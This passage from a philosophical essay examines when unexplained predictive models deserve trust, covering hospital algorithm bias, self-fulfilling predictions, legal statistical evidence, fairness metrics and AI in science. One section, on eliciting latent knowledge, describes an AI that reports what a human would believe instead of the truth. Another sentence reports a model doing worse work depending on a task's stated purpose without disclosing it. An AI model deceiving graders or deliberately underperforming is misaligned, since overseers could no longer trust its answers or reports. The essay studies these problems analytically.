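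The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with a middling score, the next year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically picked people for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, and White patients had 3.8. This was because less was spent on Black patients' care, $1,801 a year less than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

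Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing the score with other measures of health, including blood pressure and blood tests. Testing it on a million more patients' bills would only have confirmed that it predicted bills. They had to understand the programme's purpose and why sick people may receive little care. They didn't need to know how the model combined its inputs, and a perfect explanation might not have helped, since past bills and diagnoses are sensible inputs for predicting bills.

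Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but their review did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the programme had picked patients at random from each level of the score, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each level.

The mistake was fairly easy to reduce once people had found it. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. Black patients had had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, and the new version cut this excess by 84%.

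The pneumonia labels had a subtler fault of this kind. At Mount Sinai, a program read the radiologists' reports and counted a patient as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A doctor also needs to know a patient's symptoms to diagnose pneumonia, and the networks had only the image. Their AUC therefore measured how well they predicted what a radiologist would write. The reports may be close to the truth in most cases, but testing against the same reports could not show how close.

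### When a decision changes the outcome

A model's record is hardest to interpret once the model is in use, because decisions based on its predictions change the outcomes used to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

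Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they stop getting radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours are also the ones that respond best to it. The following figures are invented, and assume equal numbers of patients in each group:

| Type of tumour | Alive after six months when everyone had radiotherapy | Alive after six months when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
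| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

The new policy halves six-month survival among patients with fast-growing tumours, causing 20 more deaths per 100 patients, and leaves the other group no better off. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the difference between the groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this isn't a freak result. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the treatment helps every group at least a little, and the model withholds it from patients with a poor outlook, the AUC can't fall. The proof covers a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody. Their simulations show that the harm can occur without unusually large treatment effects.

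A model can also appear less accurate because doctors used its predictions to help patients. Suppose a model finds people at high risk of a heart attack, and their doctors give them a drug that prevents many of the attacks. High-risk and low-risk patients will then have more similar outcomes, and the model's AUC will fall. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would lose a tool that was helping to save lives.

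Checking calibration is more useful, provided people interpret the result carefully. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did. That should cause alarm, but if 60% had survived, the model would have been just as wrong and the patients would have been better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in the same simple setting, that a model which stays perfectly calibrated after doctors start using it can't have improved anyone's outcome. It has either left treatments unchanged or changed them only for patients to whom treatment makes no difference.

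Comparing patients before and after a model's introduction can also mislead, since a new drug might have arrived at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly gives some doctors access to the model. If those doctors' patients do better, the hospital should keep the model. A hospital can run the trial without explaining the model, but somebody who knew how fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy could have stopped the plan before it harmed anyone. That knowledge matters most when a trial would be too dangerous, as it was for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

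Predictions can also make themselves come true in lending. Suppose the bank offers loans to people like Anna after all, but at a high interest rate because the model puts their risk of default at 28%. Only 20% of them would default at the normal rate, but the larger repayments raise that to 28%. The model will then look perfectly calibrated in the bank's records. The bank could discover that the higher rate caused some of the defaults only by offering the normal rate to some of these borrowers at random. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, complain that researchers on the ethics of AI have given a great deal of attention to bias and very little to predictions that change what they predict.

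### Answers that nobody can grade

In all of these cases, something eventually happens that people can compare with the prediction. The patient recovers or dies, and the borrower repays or doesn't. This makes it possible to reward a forecaster for accuracy without knowing more than the forecaster does. One common method is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast of probability *p* by (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and by *p*² if it doesn't. When the true chance is *r*, the expected penalty is

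*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *r*. A forecaster does best by giving the true probability, however strange the grounds for it may be.

Advice is often harder to check than a prediction. If Dave chooses palliative care, nobody will see how long he would have lived with chemotherapy. A trial can at least show which treatment is better on average for patients like him. But if an AI system recommends a banking law to prevent crises over the next fifty years, there will be no otherwise identical country without the law to compare. People can only grade the advice by how convincing they find it, so the system can score well by giving convincing advice, whether or not it is right.

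An answer can be beyond human ability and still be easy to grade, as when a computer checks a formal proof. Grading is hard when neither later events nor a mechanical check will show whether the answer is right.

In a 2021 report called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, illustrated this difficulty with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show and operates the vault's defences. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A person watching the screen would see nothing wrong, but the system's predictions might take account of the theft, for example because it has tracked the thief's movements. The problem is how to train the system to report that the diamond is gone.

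The obvious method is to ask the system about many situations where people know the answer, and reward it for being right. But the system could get a perfect score in two quite different ways. It could report what its own calculations imply about the diamond, or it could work out what a person watching the cameras would believe and say that. These methods give different answers only when people are fooled. A perfect score on the questions people can grade is therefore equally likely under both, so in the earlier odds calculation it would multiply the odds by one, however many such questions were asked.

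This objection to relying on a track record is more serious than the ones about X-rays. Researchers can usually detect a shortcut if they find the right test, but here the cases that would expose the problem are by definition ones people can't grade. The Alignment Research Center considered several training methods, such as using AI assistants to help people grade harder questions, and described a situation in which each would fail. These are worst cases, and they don't show how often a real system would answer in the second way.

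Later work has tried to do without human graders. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) had a language model label a set of questions. Their method looks for coherent labels, meaning that the model can predict each label from the others and that the labels don't contradict one another, and then trains the model on them. On several standard tasks, this worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on labels from ordinary people. The result is encouraging, but they could measure it only because they had the correct answers. A complete account of people's mistaken beliefs can also be coherent, so coherence alone can't distinguish the two ways of answering about the diamond.

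Scientists who use AI already have a partial solution. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) discusses systems that generate detailed outputs, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so training data can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The system has to extrapolate, and AlphaFold 3 has sometimes produced elaborate structures where none exist. Such errors are hard to notice at the edge of current knowledge, where nobody is sure what the right answer should look like.

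Rathkopf is a reliabilist, but he denies that scientists can infer a system's reliability from its past results alone. He thinks they should trust the whole procedure around the system, in which researchers use what they already know about proteins to throw out some outputs and treat others with caution. This explains how people can rely on a source that regularly produces fabricated results. They can do so only on questions where a fairly mature science supplies the checks. People who want to prevent banking crises for fifty years arguably lack the kind of mature science that protein researchers have.

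### Sources that respond to how a task is described

Reliabilism is easiest to apply to an instrument such as a thermometer, which works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A system that reads a description of its task may work differently when it is being tested. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some tasks than on comparable tasks with a different stated purpose, and did not disclose this.

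A reliabilist can fairly reply that reliability always depends on conditions, and that the wording of a task is one of them. But this condition makes testing harder. A hospital knows when it has bought a new scanner, but it may not know which words in a request affect the result. Testers can describe the same task to a system in several ways and compare the results. They can also check a random sample of its everyday work, so that nothing distinguishes the checked cases from the rest. Both methods require someone who can tell good work from bad, so on questions nobody can grade, testers could not distinguish reduced effort from an honest attempt at a hard problem.

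### What would justify trusting the next prediction

When events will show whether a prediction was right, the best evidence is a recent test on a random sample of the people the model will be used on. Anna's bank would have to include in the test applicants it normally refuses, and keep lending to a few of them each year to check whether the pattern still holds. If the bank does that and watches for changes in the model's inputs, it has good reason to believe that about 28% of people like Anna will default, though it can't explain why.

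Susan needs more evidence before she relies on the model that predicts Dave's survival from photographs of his retinas. She should ask whether the test included patients from her own hospital, and whether the sickest patients were photographed with a different camera, perhaps at the bedside. She should also ask who received chemotherapy. If doctors gave it mainly to stronger patients, the model's accuracy on those patients may not show what chemotherapy would do for Dave. A trial that assigned chemotherapy at random would show its effect, and a second trial comparing doctors with and without the model would show whether using the model helps patients.

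When a score stands in for something harder to measure, such as medical need, people should trust it only as far as it agrees with independent measures of that need. The agreement should hold at the level where the decision is made and for each kind of patient, because a good average can hide a large error in one group.

People may be able to check parts of a system's advice even when nobody can grade the whole. A government considering the fifty-year banking law could verify the system's account of past crises, test its short-term forecasts, and include questions whose answers only the testers know. Success would be some evidence for the rest of the advice, but only if the system answers hard questions the same way it answers easy ones, which is uncertain. The government would do better to start with a version of the law that it can easily repeal, and to adopt the rest only if economists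 find the reasons for it convincing without relying on the system's record.

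## Whether it is fair to treat a person by an unexplained pattern

Anna's bank may have tested its typing pattern so well that it knows about 28% of people like her will default. She could still object that the bank is judging her by what other people did with their loans. Philosophers of law have argued about this sort of complaint since the 1970s, mostly through an example by L. Jonathan Cohen, which Schauer (2021) quotes in full in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*.

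A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The other 501 climbed over the fence. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can tell who paid. They pick one spectator and sue him for the price of admission. A civil court only has to decide which side is more likely to be right, and the chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%. If both possible mistakes are equally bad, the biopsy formula sets the threshold at 50%, so he should lose. Yet most people think that would be unjust. The organisers could also sue everyone else with equally strong evidence, and if they won every case, they would collect 499 fees from people who had already paid.

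Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, imagine that only ten of the thousand spectators bought tickets. Any given spectator is then 99% likely to be guilty. It still seems wrong to convict him on that figure alone, even though a video that was no more reliable would be acceptable evidence. If the bank's evidence about Anna lacks whatever makes the video acceptable, she may have a good complaint.

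### What the statistics lack

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, thinks purely statistical evidence lacks a causal link to the event it is used to prove. In her example, a taxi weaving across the road at night forces a woman to swerve and crash, and six of the town's ten taxis belong to a company called Red Cab. Testimony from a witness who saw a red taxi would be evidence against the company, because the taxi's colour would explain what the witness saw. So would a drunken party Red Cab held for its drivers that evening, because it would help explain the accident. The company's share of the taxis neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

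Thomson accepts some statistical evidence about individual cases. Suppose a company refuses to hire someone, and figures show that the racial makeup of its staff differs greatly from that of the local population. She counts these figures as evidence about the refusal, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the refusal.

A forecast can't rest on the effects of something that hasn't happened yet, so on Thomson's view it needs evidence of a cause that already exists. Anna's typing would be such evidence if carelessness makes people both type in lower case and forget repayments, because it would be a sign of something in her that could lead to default. If people who type that way just happen to live where jobs are insecure, her typing is much weaker evidence about her. Nobody knows why the pattern holds, so nobody knows whether it meets Thomson's requirement.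 The bank could investigate, for instance by checking whether customers who type in lower case also miss appointments.

An inscrutable model can more easily meet the demand for a causal link. If pneumonia causes a shadow on a patient's lung and a network responds to the shadow, that link exists even though no one can follow the network's calculations.

Enoch and colleagues appeal instead to *sensitivity*. A person's belief is sensitive if she probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. They compare two kinds of evidence that a company's bus caused an accident, the company's 70% share of the buses in the area and the testimony of a witness who identifies buses correctly 70% of the time. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same. Similarly, a court that relied only on the number of gatecrashers would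 have convicted the spectator even if he had bought a ticket.

Applied to predictions, this test doesn't separate those that people can explain from those they can't:

| Evidence | Can people explain the connection? | Would it probably have been different if the conclusion were false? |
|---|---|---|
| A network detects pneumonia from the lungs | Not fully | Yes |
| A network detects "pneumonia" by recognising the hospital | Yes, once they find the shortcut | No |
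| An insurer expects a 19-year-old to crash because of his age | Yes | No |
| A bank expects Anna to default because of her typing | No | Nobody knows |

Sensitivity rightly counts against shortcuts, but it also counts against many ordinary forecasts. For example, the young driver would be 19 whether or not he was going to crash. Another problem, raised in Ross's survey *Recent work on the proof paradox*, is that a false verdict can never be sensitive, since the court reached it even though it was false. But a court misled by several convincing witnesses may still have judged the evidence correctly.

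Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children, one that convicts people only on philosophically respectable evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* they revisit their account and again distinguish explaining the intuition from vindicating it.

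Their practical reason for distrusting the statistics is that relying on them can remove people's incentive to behave well. If 98% of a crowd are gatecrashers and the court will convict anyone in the crowd, a man at the gate has no reason to buy a ticket. Ross replies that the man would have a reason to get a receipt. The argument also has limited force against the bank, because Anna wants to keep her credit record clean and so has a reason to repay however the bank chose her. But it does favour judging borrowers by their past repayments rather than by their typing, because only the first method rewards people for repaying.

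The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge. Civil courts need only a probability above 50%, so Moss allows for knowledge of probabilities, such as knowing that a company is *probably* liable. To know this, a court must rule out certain ways it could be wrong, including the possibility that this case is an exception to the general pattern. Moss thinks people often have a moral duty to keep that possibility in mind when they judge someone. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, rejects the account, objecting that it depends crucially on this duty.

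If Moss is right, acting on unexplained patterns is especially hard to justify, because the bank doesn't know what would make Anna an exception and so can't look for it. Taken strictly, though, the demand would forbid most lending decisions, because no bank can rule out every way an ordinary applicant might differ from what it predicts.

One reason to take it less strictly outside a courtroom is that, as Ross points out, a court has to treat someone as either guilty or not, while other people can act on a belief that something is only probable. The bank can refuse Anna a loan without claiming that she *will* default or blaming her for anything. Enoch and colleagues also note that people often see nothing suspicious in using statistics to share out resources or take precautions. Even courts make exceptions. When patients couldn't tell which manufacturer had made a harmful drug, some American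 courts made the companies pay according to their market share.

### Every judgement generalises

In the more recent of his two replies to Cohen, Schauer argues that courts start with a specific act, rather than starting with a person and asking whether he did something wrong. There were 501 separate climbs over the fence, and without further evidence the chance that this spectator made any particular one of them is 1 in 1,000. Schauer compares him to a man who admits in a bar that he committed one of the city's ten recent burglaries but won't say which.

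This works better for burglary than for the rodeo, where the organisers want the same fee no matter when the man climbed over. Schauer accepts that it also doesn't settle the bus case, because everyone knows which accident is in question. He also doubts that courts are always right to insist on a specific act. Suppose four women independently accuse a man of sexual assault, and each accusation is 80% likely to be true. A court that requires a probability above 90% for each charge would acquit him of all four, although the chance that he is guilty of at least one assault is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84%.

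The older reply, which matters more for predictions, is that every judgement about an individual relies on generalisations (Schauer, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, 2003). A court believes a witness who has good eyesight and stood close by because such witnesses are usually right. A loan officer who meets Anna and decides she seems honest is relying on how other people who seemed honest turned out. He is also using a pattern, probably one that nobody has tested, though he may feel that he is treating her as an individual.

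Other legal scholars have reached similar conclusions. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) points out that doctors during the COVID-19 pandemic gave priority to patients with lung conditions because of how others with those conditions had fared. On this account, treating someone as an individual requires considering the relevant facts about her, but it doesn't forbid using facts about other people. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq concludes that the lack of individual treatment can't justify a general right to have a person decide. He would usually prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

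Schauer's older reply refutes the claim that predicting someone's behaviour from a group she belongs to always wrongs her. It doesn't show that every generalisation is fair, and some kinds of unfairness are much harder to find when nobody can explain the pattern.

### Race in an X-ray

Leaving race out of a hospital's data isn't enough to avoid racial bias, because a model can infer race from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which doctors can't tell from the same images. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

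The obvious explanations didn't account for the networks' ability to predict race from X-rays. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density did so with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still predict race when the images were filtered so heavily that a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays. William Lotter found in 2024 that part of the signal for race in chest X-rays came from how staff had taken and processed the images, and that correcting for this reduced a bias towards missing disease in some groups.

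A network that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose pneumonia. But if doctors have missed more disease in Black patients, a network trained on those doctors' diagnoses could learn to do the same, even if a patient's race is not one of its inputs. The score that underestimated Black patients' medical needs didn't use race as an input either.

Leaving a trait out of a model can also do harm. Castro notes in *Just Machines* that women in some places reoffend less often than men. Suppose 30% of men and 15% of women with a certain record reoffend, and four in five people with that record are men. A model that ignores sex will assign everyone with that record a risk of 27%, which is nearly twice the true figure for the women. But including race does not reliably prevent errors. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes formulas for prescribing warfarin, a drug that prevents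 blood clots, that included race but recommended doses that were too low for Black patients. In most of the studies behind the formulas, over 95% of the patients were white.

Checking a model's results for each group is more useful, though people disagree about which results should be equal. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the score used by American courts, wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. The company that developed COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race, and both claims were correct.

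Suppose a model labels people "high risk" or "low risk" in two groups of 1,000. In both groups, 60% of those labelled high risk reoffend and 20% of those labelled low risk do, so the labels mean the same for everyone. In one group, 500 people are labelled high risk, so the model wrongly flags 200 of the 600 who don't reoffend, or 33%. In the other, 200 are labelled high risk, and it wrongly flags 80 of 720, or 11%. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect model usually can't equalise both the meaning of its labels and its false-positive rates. More data about the model won't settle which matters more. Castro argues that neither kind of equality is necessary or sufficient for fairness, because both measure only whether the model applies its rules evenly.

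In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) imagine a mother whose career has gaps because she couldn't find affordable childcare. An accurate model gives her the same risk of default as a man who has had no such disadvantage, and the lender refuses both. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think this treats unlike cases alike, because injustice helped to cause her risk but not his.

A lender can take account of that only if it knows why each person's risk is high. With an unexplained pattern it may never find out, so the lack of explanation is itself a problem, even if the predictions are accurate. The lender still shouldn't necessarily give her the same loan, because a default could leave her worse off. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that changing laws and institutions may often be better than changing the model. Cheaper childcare, for example, would reduce her risk of default,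 which a more generous lending threshold would not do.

### When equally good models disagree

Rudin's argument for readable models relied on the idea that many models are often about equally accurate, which helps a developer find a simple one. This is less good for the people being judged, because their results can depend on which model the developer happened to choose. For example, two models that are each correct for 900 of 1,000 people could make their mistakes on different people, and so disagree about 200 of them.

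Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, used records of American defendants to measure how often models with similar accuracy give different predictions for the same person. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of the people. Across all models within that margin, 44% of the people could have received a different prediction. The choice among these models may depend on something as trivial as the random numbers used to start training.

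It isn't obvious that treating a person by an unexplained pattern wrongs them, even if it looks arbitrary. An employer with one job and two equally good candidates can reasonably choose by tossing a coin. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that people have no general right against arbitrary decisions, but that a person is wronged when one algorithm, or several similar ones, shuts them out of a wide range of opportunities without good reason.

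Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten will reject a particular good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, it is one in ten. The average error rate is 10% in both cases, so testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the difference.

Human prejudice can also shut people out everywhere, and being rejected everywhere is sometimes fair. Every hospital, for example, ought to reject a surgeon whose hands shake badly. Creel and Hellman's argument is therefore most convincing when equally good models disagree about a person. It gets stronger when the pattern is unexplained, because a rejected applicant can't work on the supposed weakness or explain why it doesn't matter for a particular job.

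Their remedy doesn't depend on explanations, though. They suggest making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness. Anna's bank could train 100 equally accurate models and see how many put her risk above 25%. If 95 did, a refusal could hardly be put down to chance. If 52 did, the bank could ask for her bank statements, or lend to some of the applicants in her position at random. Averaging the 100 models would make her result more stable, but if every lender used the same average, she would still have no other lender to turn to.

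Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text, and found that the systems failed on the same cases more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. To show the same for credit or jobs, researchers would need to follow individual applicants across companies and compare how often the same people were refused before and after the companies adopted similar models.

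### Unwelcome inferences

Sometimes the prediction itself is the problem, whatever anyone decides afterwards. Wang and Kosinski (2018) used photographs from an American dating website to predict whether people were gay, which they inferred from the gender of the partners people were looking for. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, their model correctly distinguished them 81% of the time. For women, the figure was 71%. People shown the same photographs were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. With five photographs of each person, the model's accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women.

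Those figures come from comparing pairs, so they exaggerate how well the model could pick gay people out of a crowd. In a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, the 100 with the highest scores included 47 gay men. The other 53 were not gay, but a country that punishes homosexuality could still target them because of their scores.

Wang and Kosinski suggested that the model relied partly on differences in face shape, which they linked to hormones before birth. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018), in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, offered a simpler explanation. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in habits such as how often they wore glasses or make-up. They also pointed to the angles from which people photograph themselves.

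John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) repeated the work with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. His network was right for 68% of men and 77% of women. When he trained another on faces so blurred that little more than colour and brightness remained, it was still right for 63% and 72%. This suggests that much of the signal had little to do with the details of people's faces. But his models' predictions held up when people changed their make-up, glasses or pose, which counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation. Leuner concluded that it remained unclear how much of the signal came from the shape of the face and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

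Researchers could help settle whether Wang and Kosinski's biological explanation is right by photographing volunteers with the same camera and lighting, neutral expressions, and no make-up or glasses. If the model failed on these pictures, the explanation would lose most of its support. The classifier of "criminal" faces needed a similar test.

Whether the model detects grooming or bone structure matters for science and for whether it would work on passport photographs. It matters less for the people in the dating profiles, because either kind of model can expose them just as effectively. Greater accuracy would not answer their objection, since it would expose more of them.

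People can usually protect a secret only if they know what gives it away. Someone who doesn't want her employer to know her religion can avoid mentioning it, but she can't hide a pattern that nobody has identified. A reasonable rule is that an organisation shouldn't infer what it would have no right to ask. This rule is easy to apply to a model built to detect sexual orientation, but a bank that predicts defaults with a model it can't interpret might be using the same information without knowing it. The bank could check by asking volunteers to state their orientation confidentially and testing whether the model's scores differ between gay and straight borrowers with the same repayment record. A difference would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove what caused it.

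### Help and burdens

A doctor named Webster developed the Opioid Risk Tool, a short questionnaire published in 2005, to identify patients who might need closer observation while taking strong painkillers. It asks about things like age and family history of drug abuse, and asks women whether they were sexually abused as children. *Supervising Automated Decisions* reports that doctors have instead used it to refuse or withdraw painkillers, sometimes from people in severe pain.

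The questions and their accuracy were the same in both uses, but a mistake in the second does far more harm. The threshold for the second use should therefore be higher, just as it was higher for operations than for biopsies. A 10% risk of addiction may justify watching a patient but not leaving her in severe pain.

*Supervising Automated Decisions* adds an objection that doesn't depend on accuracy. When an institution imposes a burden on some people to benefit others, it should, where possible, give them a chance to avoid it by choosing differently. A woman who is burdened because she was abused as a child has no such chance. People rarely raise this objection when a prediction is used to help someone. Few thought it unfair to vaccinate patients with lung conditions early, though those patients hadn't chosen their conditions either.

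Chicago's list of people at risk of violence, the Strategic Subject List, went from helping people to burdening them in much the same way. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared 426 people on an early version with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that police had used the list to look for suspects, even though a person might have been on it largely because he was in danger of becoming a victim.

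So the standard for a prediction should depend on its use, but even a prediction used to offer help needs justification. Help is often scarce, and a flawed prediction can keep it from people who need it, as happened when the hospital programme overlooked sick Black patients. An offer of help can also be a burden. Neighbours who see a police officer visit someone with a leaflet about job training may conclude that the police are interested in that person. Organisations may also be tempted to reuse a score for another purpose, so one that justified a score as a way to offer help should have to justify it again before using it to punish or exclude anyone.

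People can test whether a programme helps. Chicago could have offered social services to half the people on its list at random, kept their names from detectives, and counted how many in each half were later shot. Anna's bank could run a similar test with much less at stake. Instead of refusing people who type in lower case, it could lend to them on the usual terms and text half of them an extra reminder before each payment. If the pattern is wrong about Anna, she will at worst have received a few unnecessary reminders.

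## Learning from a prediction instead of acting on it

Anna's bank could try to explain the typing pattern without changing how it lends. Staff could phone 200 defaulters who had typed in lower case and 200 who had used capitals, and ask them what went wrong. If far more of the lower-case typists had forgotten a payment, forgetfulness would be worth investigating as the reason for the pattern. If both groups gave the same answers, the bank would have wasted some staff time, but nobody would have been refused a loan because of the pattern.

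Because these mistakes are cheap, a model can be wrong most of the time and still be useful for choosing what to study. Suppose a model suggests 100 molecules as new antibiotics and only five work. If each laboratory test costs $10,000 and each success is worth $1 million, the laboratory spends $1 million and gets $5 million worth of successes. It would still be reckless for a doctor to give patients the same molecules untested.

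Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, write the value of pursuing an idea as

*P*(accept)*V*(accept) + *P*(reject)*V*(reject) + *P*(undecided)*V*(undecided) − expected cost.

Each *P* is the chance that scientists will accept the idea, reject it or stay undecided if they pursue it, and each *V* is how much that result would help them. Rejecting an idea can be valuable because it rules something out. A model can therefore justify a study by making an idea more plausible, suggesting one that would matter more if it were true, or making an idea easier to test. The model's accuracy on test data is only part of the case. Scientists may have good reason to follow up a prediction that fits what they already know, even if the model's record is mixed, but little reason to follow up one that comes from a shortcut.

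### Discovery and justification

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the *context of discovery*, which is how scientists arrive at an idea, from the *context of justification*, which is how they show that it is right. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because of the evidence for it, so they did not have to decide whether daydreams are reliable.

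Duede (2022) argues that philosophers are too pessimistic about opaque models in science because they overlook this distinction. One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot partly by geometric measurements, such as the volume of the space around it, and partly by algebraic quantities, such as a whole number called the signature. Davies and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of description were connected, so they trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021). The network was right 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

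They then measured which inputs affected the network's answers most, and found that three did nearly all the work. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed that twice the signature always stays close to it, within a margin that depends only on the volume. This was false, and they found counterexamples themselves. But they were able to prove a related result. For a knot *K* with signature σ,

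|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³,

where *c* is a constant and inj(*K*) measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. The proof doesn't mention the network, so a mathematician can check it without knowing that the network ever existed. The network's mistakes and the false guess cost some time, but they did nothing to weaken the theorem.

Most science doesn't separate the two contexts so clearly. Rathkopf objects that scientists often rely on a model's outputs before anybody has tested them. AlphaFold's public database contains over 214 million predicted protein structures. Nobody will ever check most of them, because finding a single structure by experiment can take weeks or months. A biologist who plans a year of experiments around one of these structures is already treating it as probably true.

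Another objection is that a model may determine what people test. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2025) raises concerns about systems that recommend questions, hypotheses and experiments to scientists, and a 2026 version of the paper describes this as automating the agenda-setting that researchers now do themselves. If a model never suggests the experiment that would refute a theory, scientists may keep believing the theory even after running every suggested test properly.

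*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) shows how this can happen. Two AI agents were each given measurements and had to find the equation behind them. In each of 12 rounds, each agent proposed equations and chose two new points to measure. The true curve had a narrow peak that covered 7% of the range of one input, and the starting data missed it. Points chosen at random would land in the peak at least once in 82% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured a point there in 19 of 32 trials (59%), and GPT-6.1-Sol did so in one.

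The agents, especially GPT-6.1-Sol, tended to measure where their best equations disagreed, which is a standard way to design experiments. But those equations were all smooth curves that agreed in the gap where the peak was, so this method gave the agents no reason to measure there. Always measuring the middle of the widest gap would have found the peak in all 32 trials. The agents were much better at using surprising evidence than at finding it. Across a larger set of trials, Sonnet worked out the correct equation in all ten trials in which it measured at least three different places within the peak.

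This was an artificial task, and the agents couldn't run code, so the results don't show how often such failures occur in real laboratories. They do suggest a simple precaution: reserving some experiments that no current theory or model recommends. Duede's distinction still explains why an opaque model can lead to a well-supported result, but it can't show that scientists have tested the right things.

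Models can also make suggestions too easy to produce. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which a model makes weak ideas look promising or scientists pursue poor ideas because they are easy to pursue. They cite a study by Si and colleagues in which expert researchers carried out research ideas from language models and from people, and the models' ideas were less fruitful. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) adds that AI systems can produce more work than human reviewers can check. In that case, a model that doubles the number of hypotheses may not increase the number that researchers properly justify.

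### What the judges saw in a face

Some researchers have tried to find out what a model has learned and turn it into something people can use. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network to predict from a defendant's police photograph whether a judge would jail him before trial. Unlike Wu and Zhang's classifier, it predicted the judge's behavior rather than the defendant's. The photograph alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Jailing rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest scores, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

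Age, sex, race, skin colour and facial features that psychologists already knew about, such as looking trustworthy, explained little of the network's success. To find out what else affected its predictions, Ludwig and Mullainathan had a program gradually alter a photograph until the predicted chance of jail was as high or as low as possible. The resulting pairs of artificial faces differed only in features that affected the prediction, whereas two real faces would also have differed in many irrelevant ways.

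People can see almost anything in an ambiguous picture, so the researchers tested volunteers instead of interpreting the pairs themselves. They paid the volunteers to guess which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk of jail, and told them whether they were right. The volunteers' accuracy rose from slightly above chance to nearly 70%. Many of them independently said that one face looked tidier and better groomed than the other. A separate group then rated real photographs for grooming, and the ratings matched the network's predictions. When the researchers repeated the process with grooming held constant, people named a second feature, a wide or heavy face.

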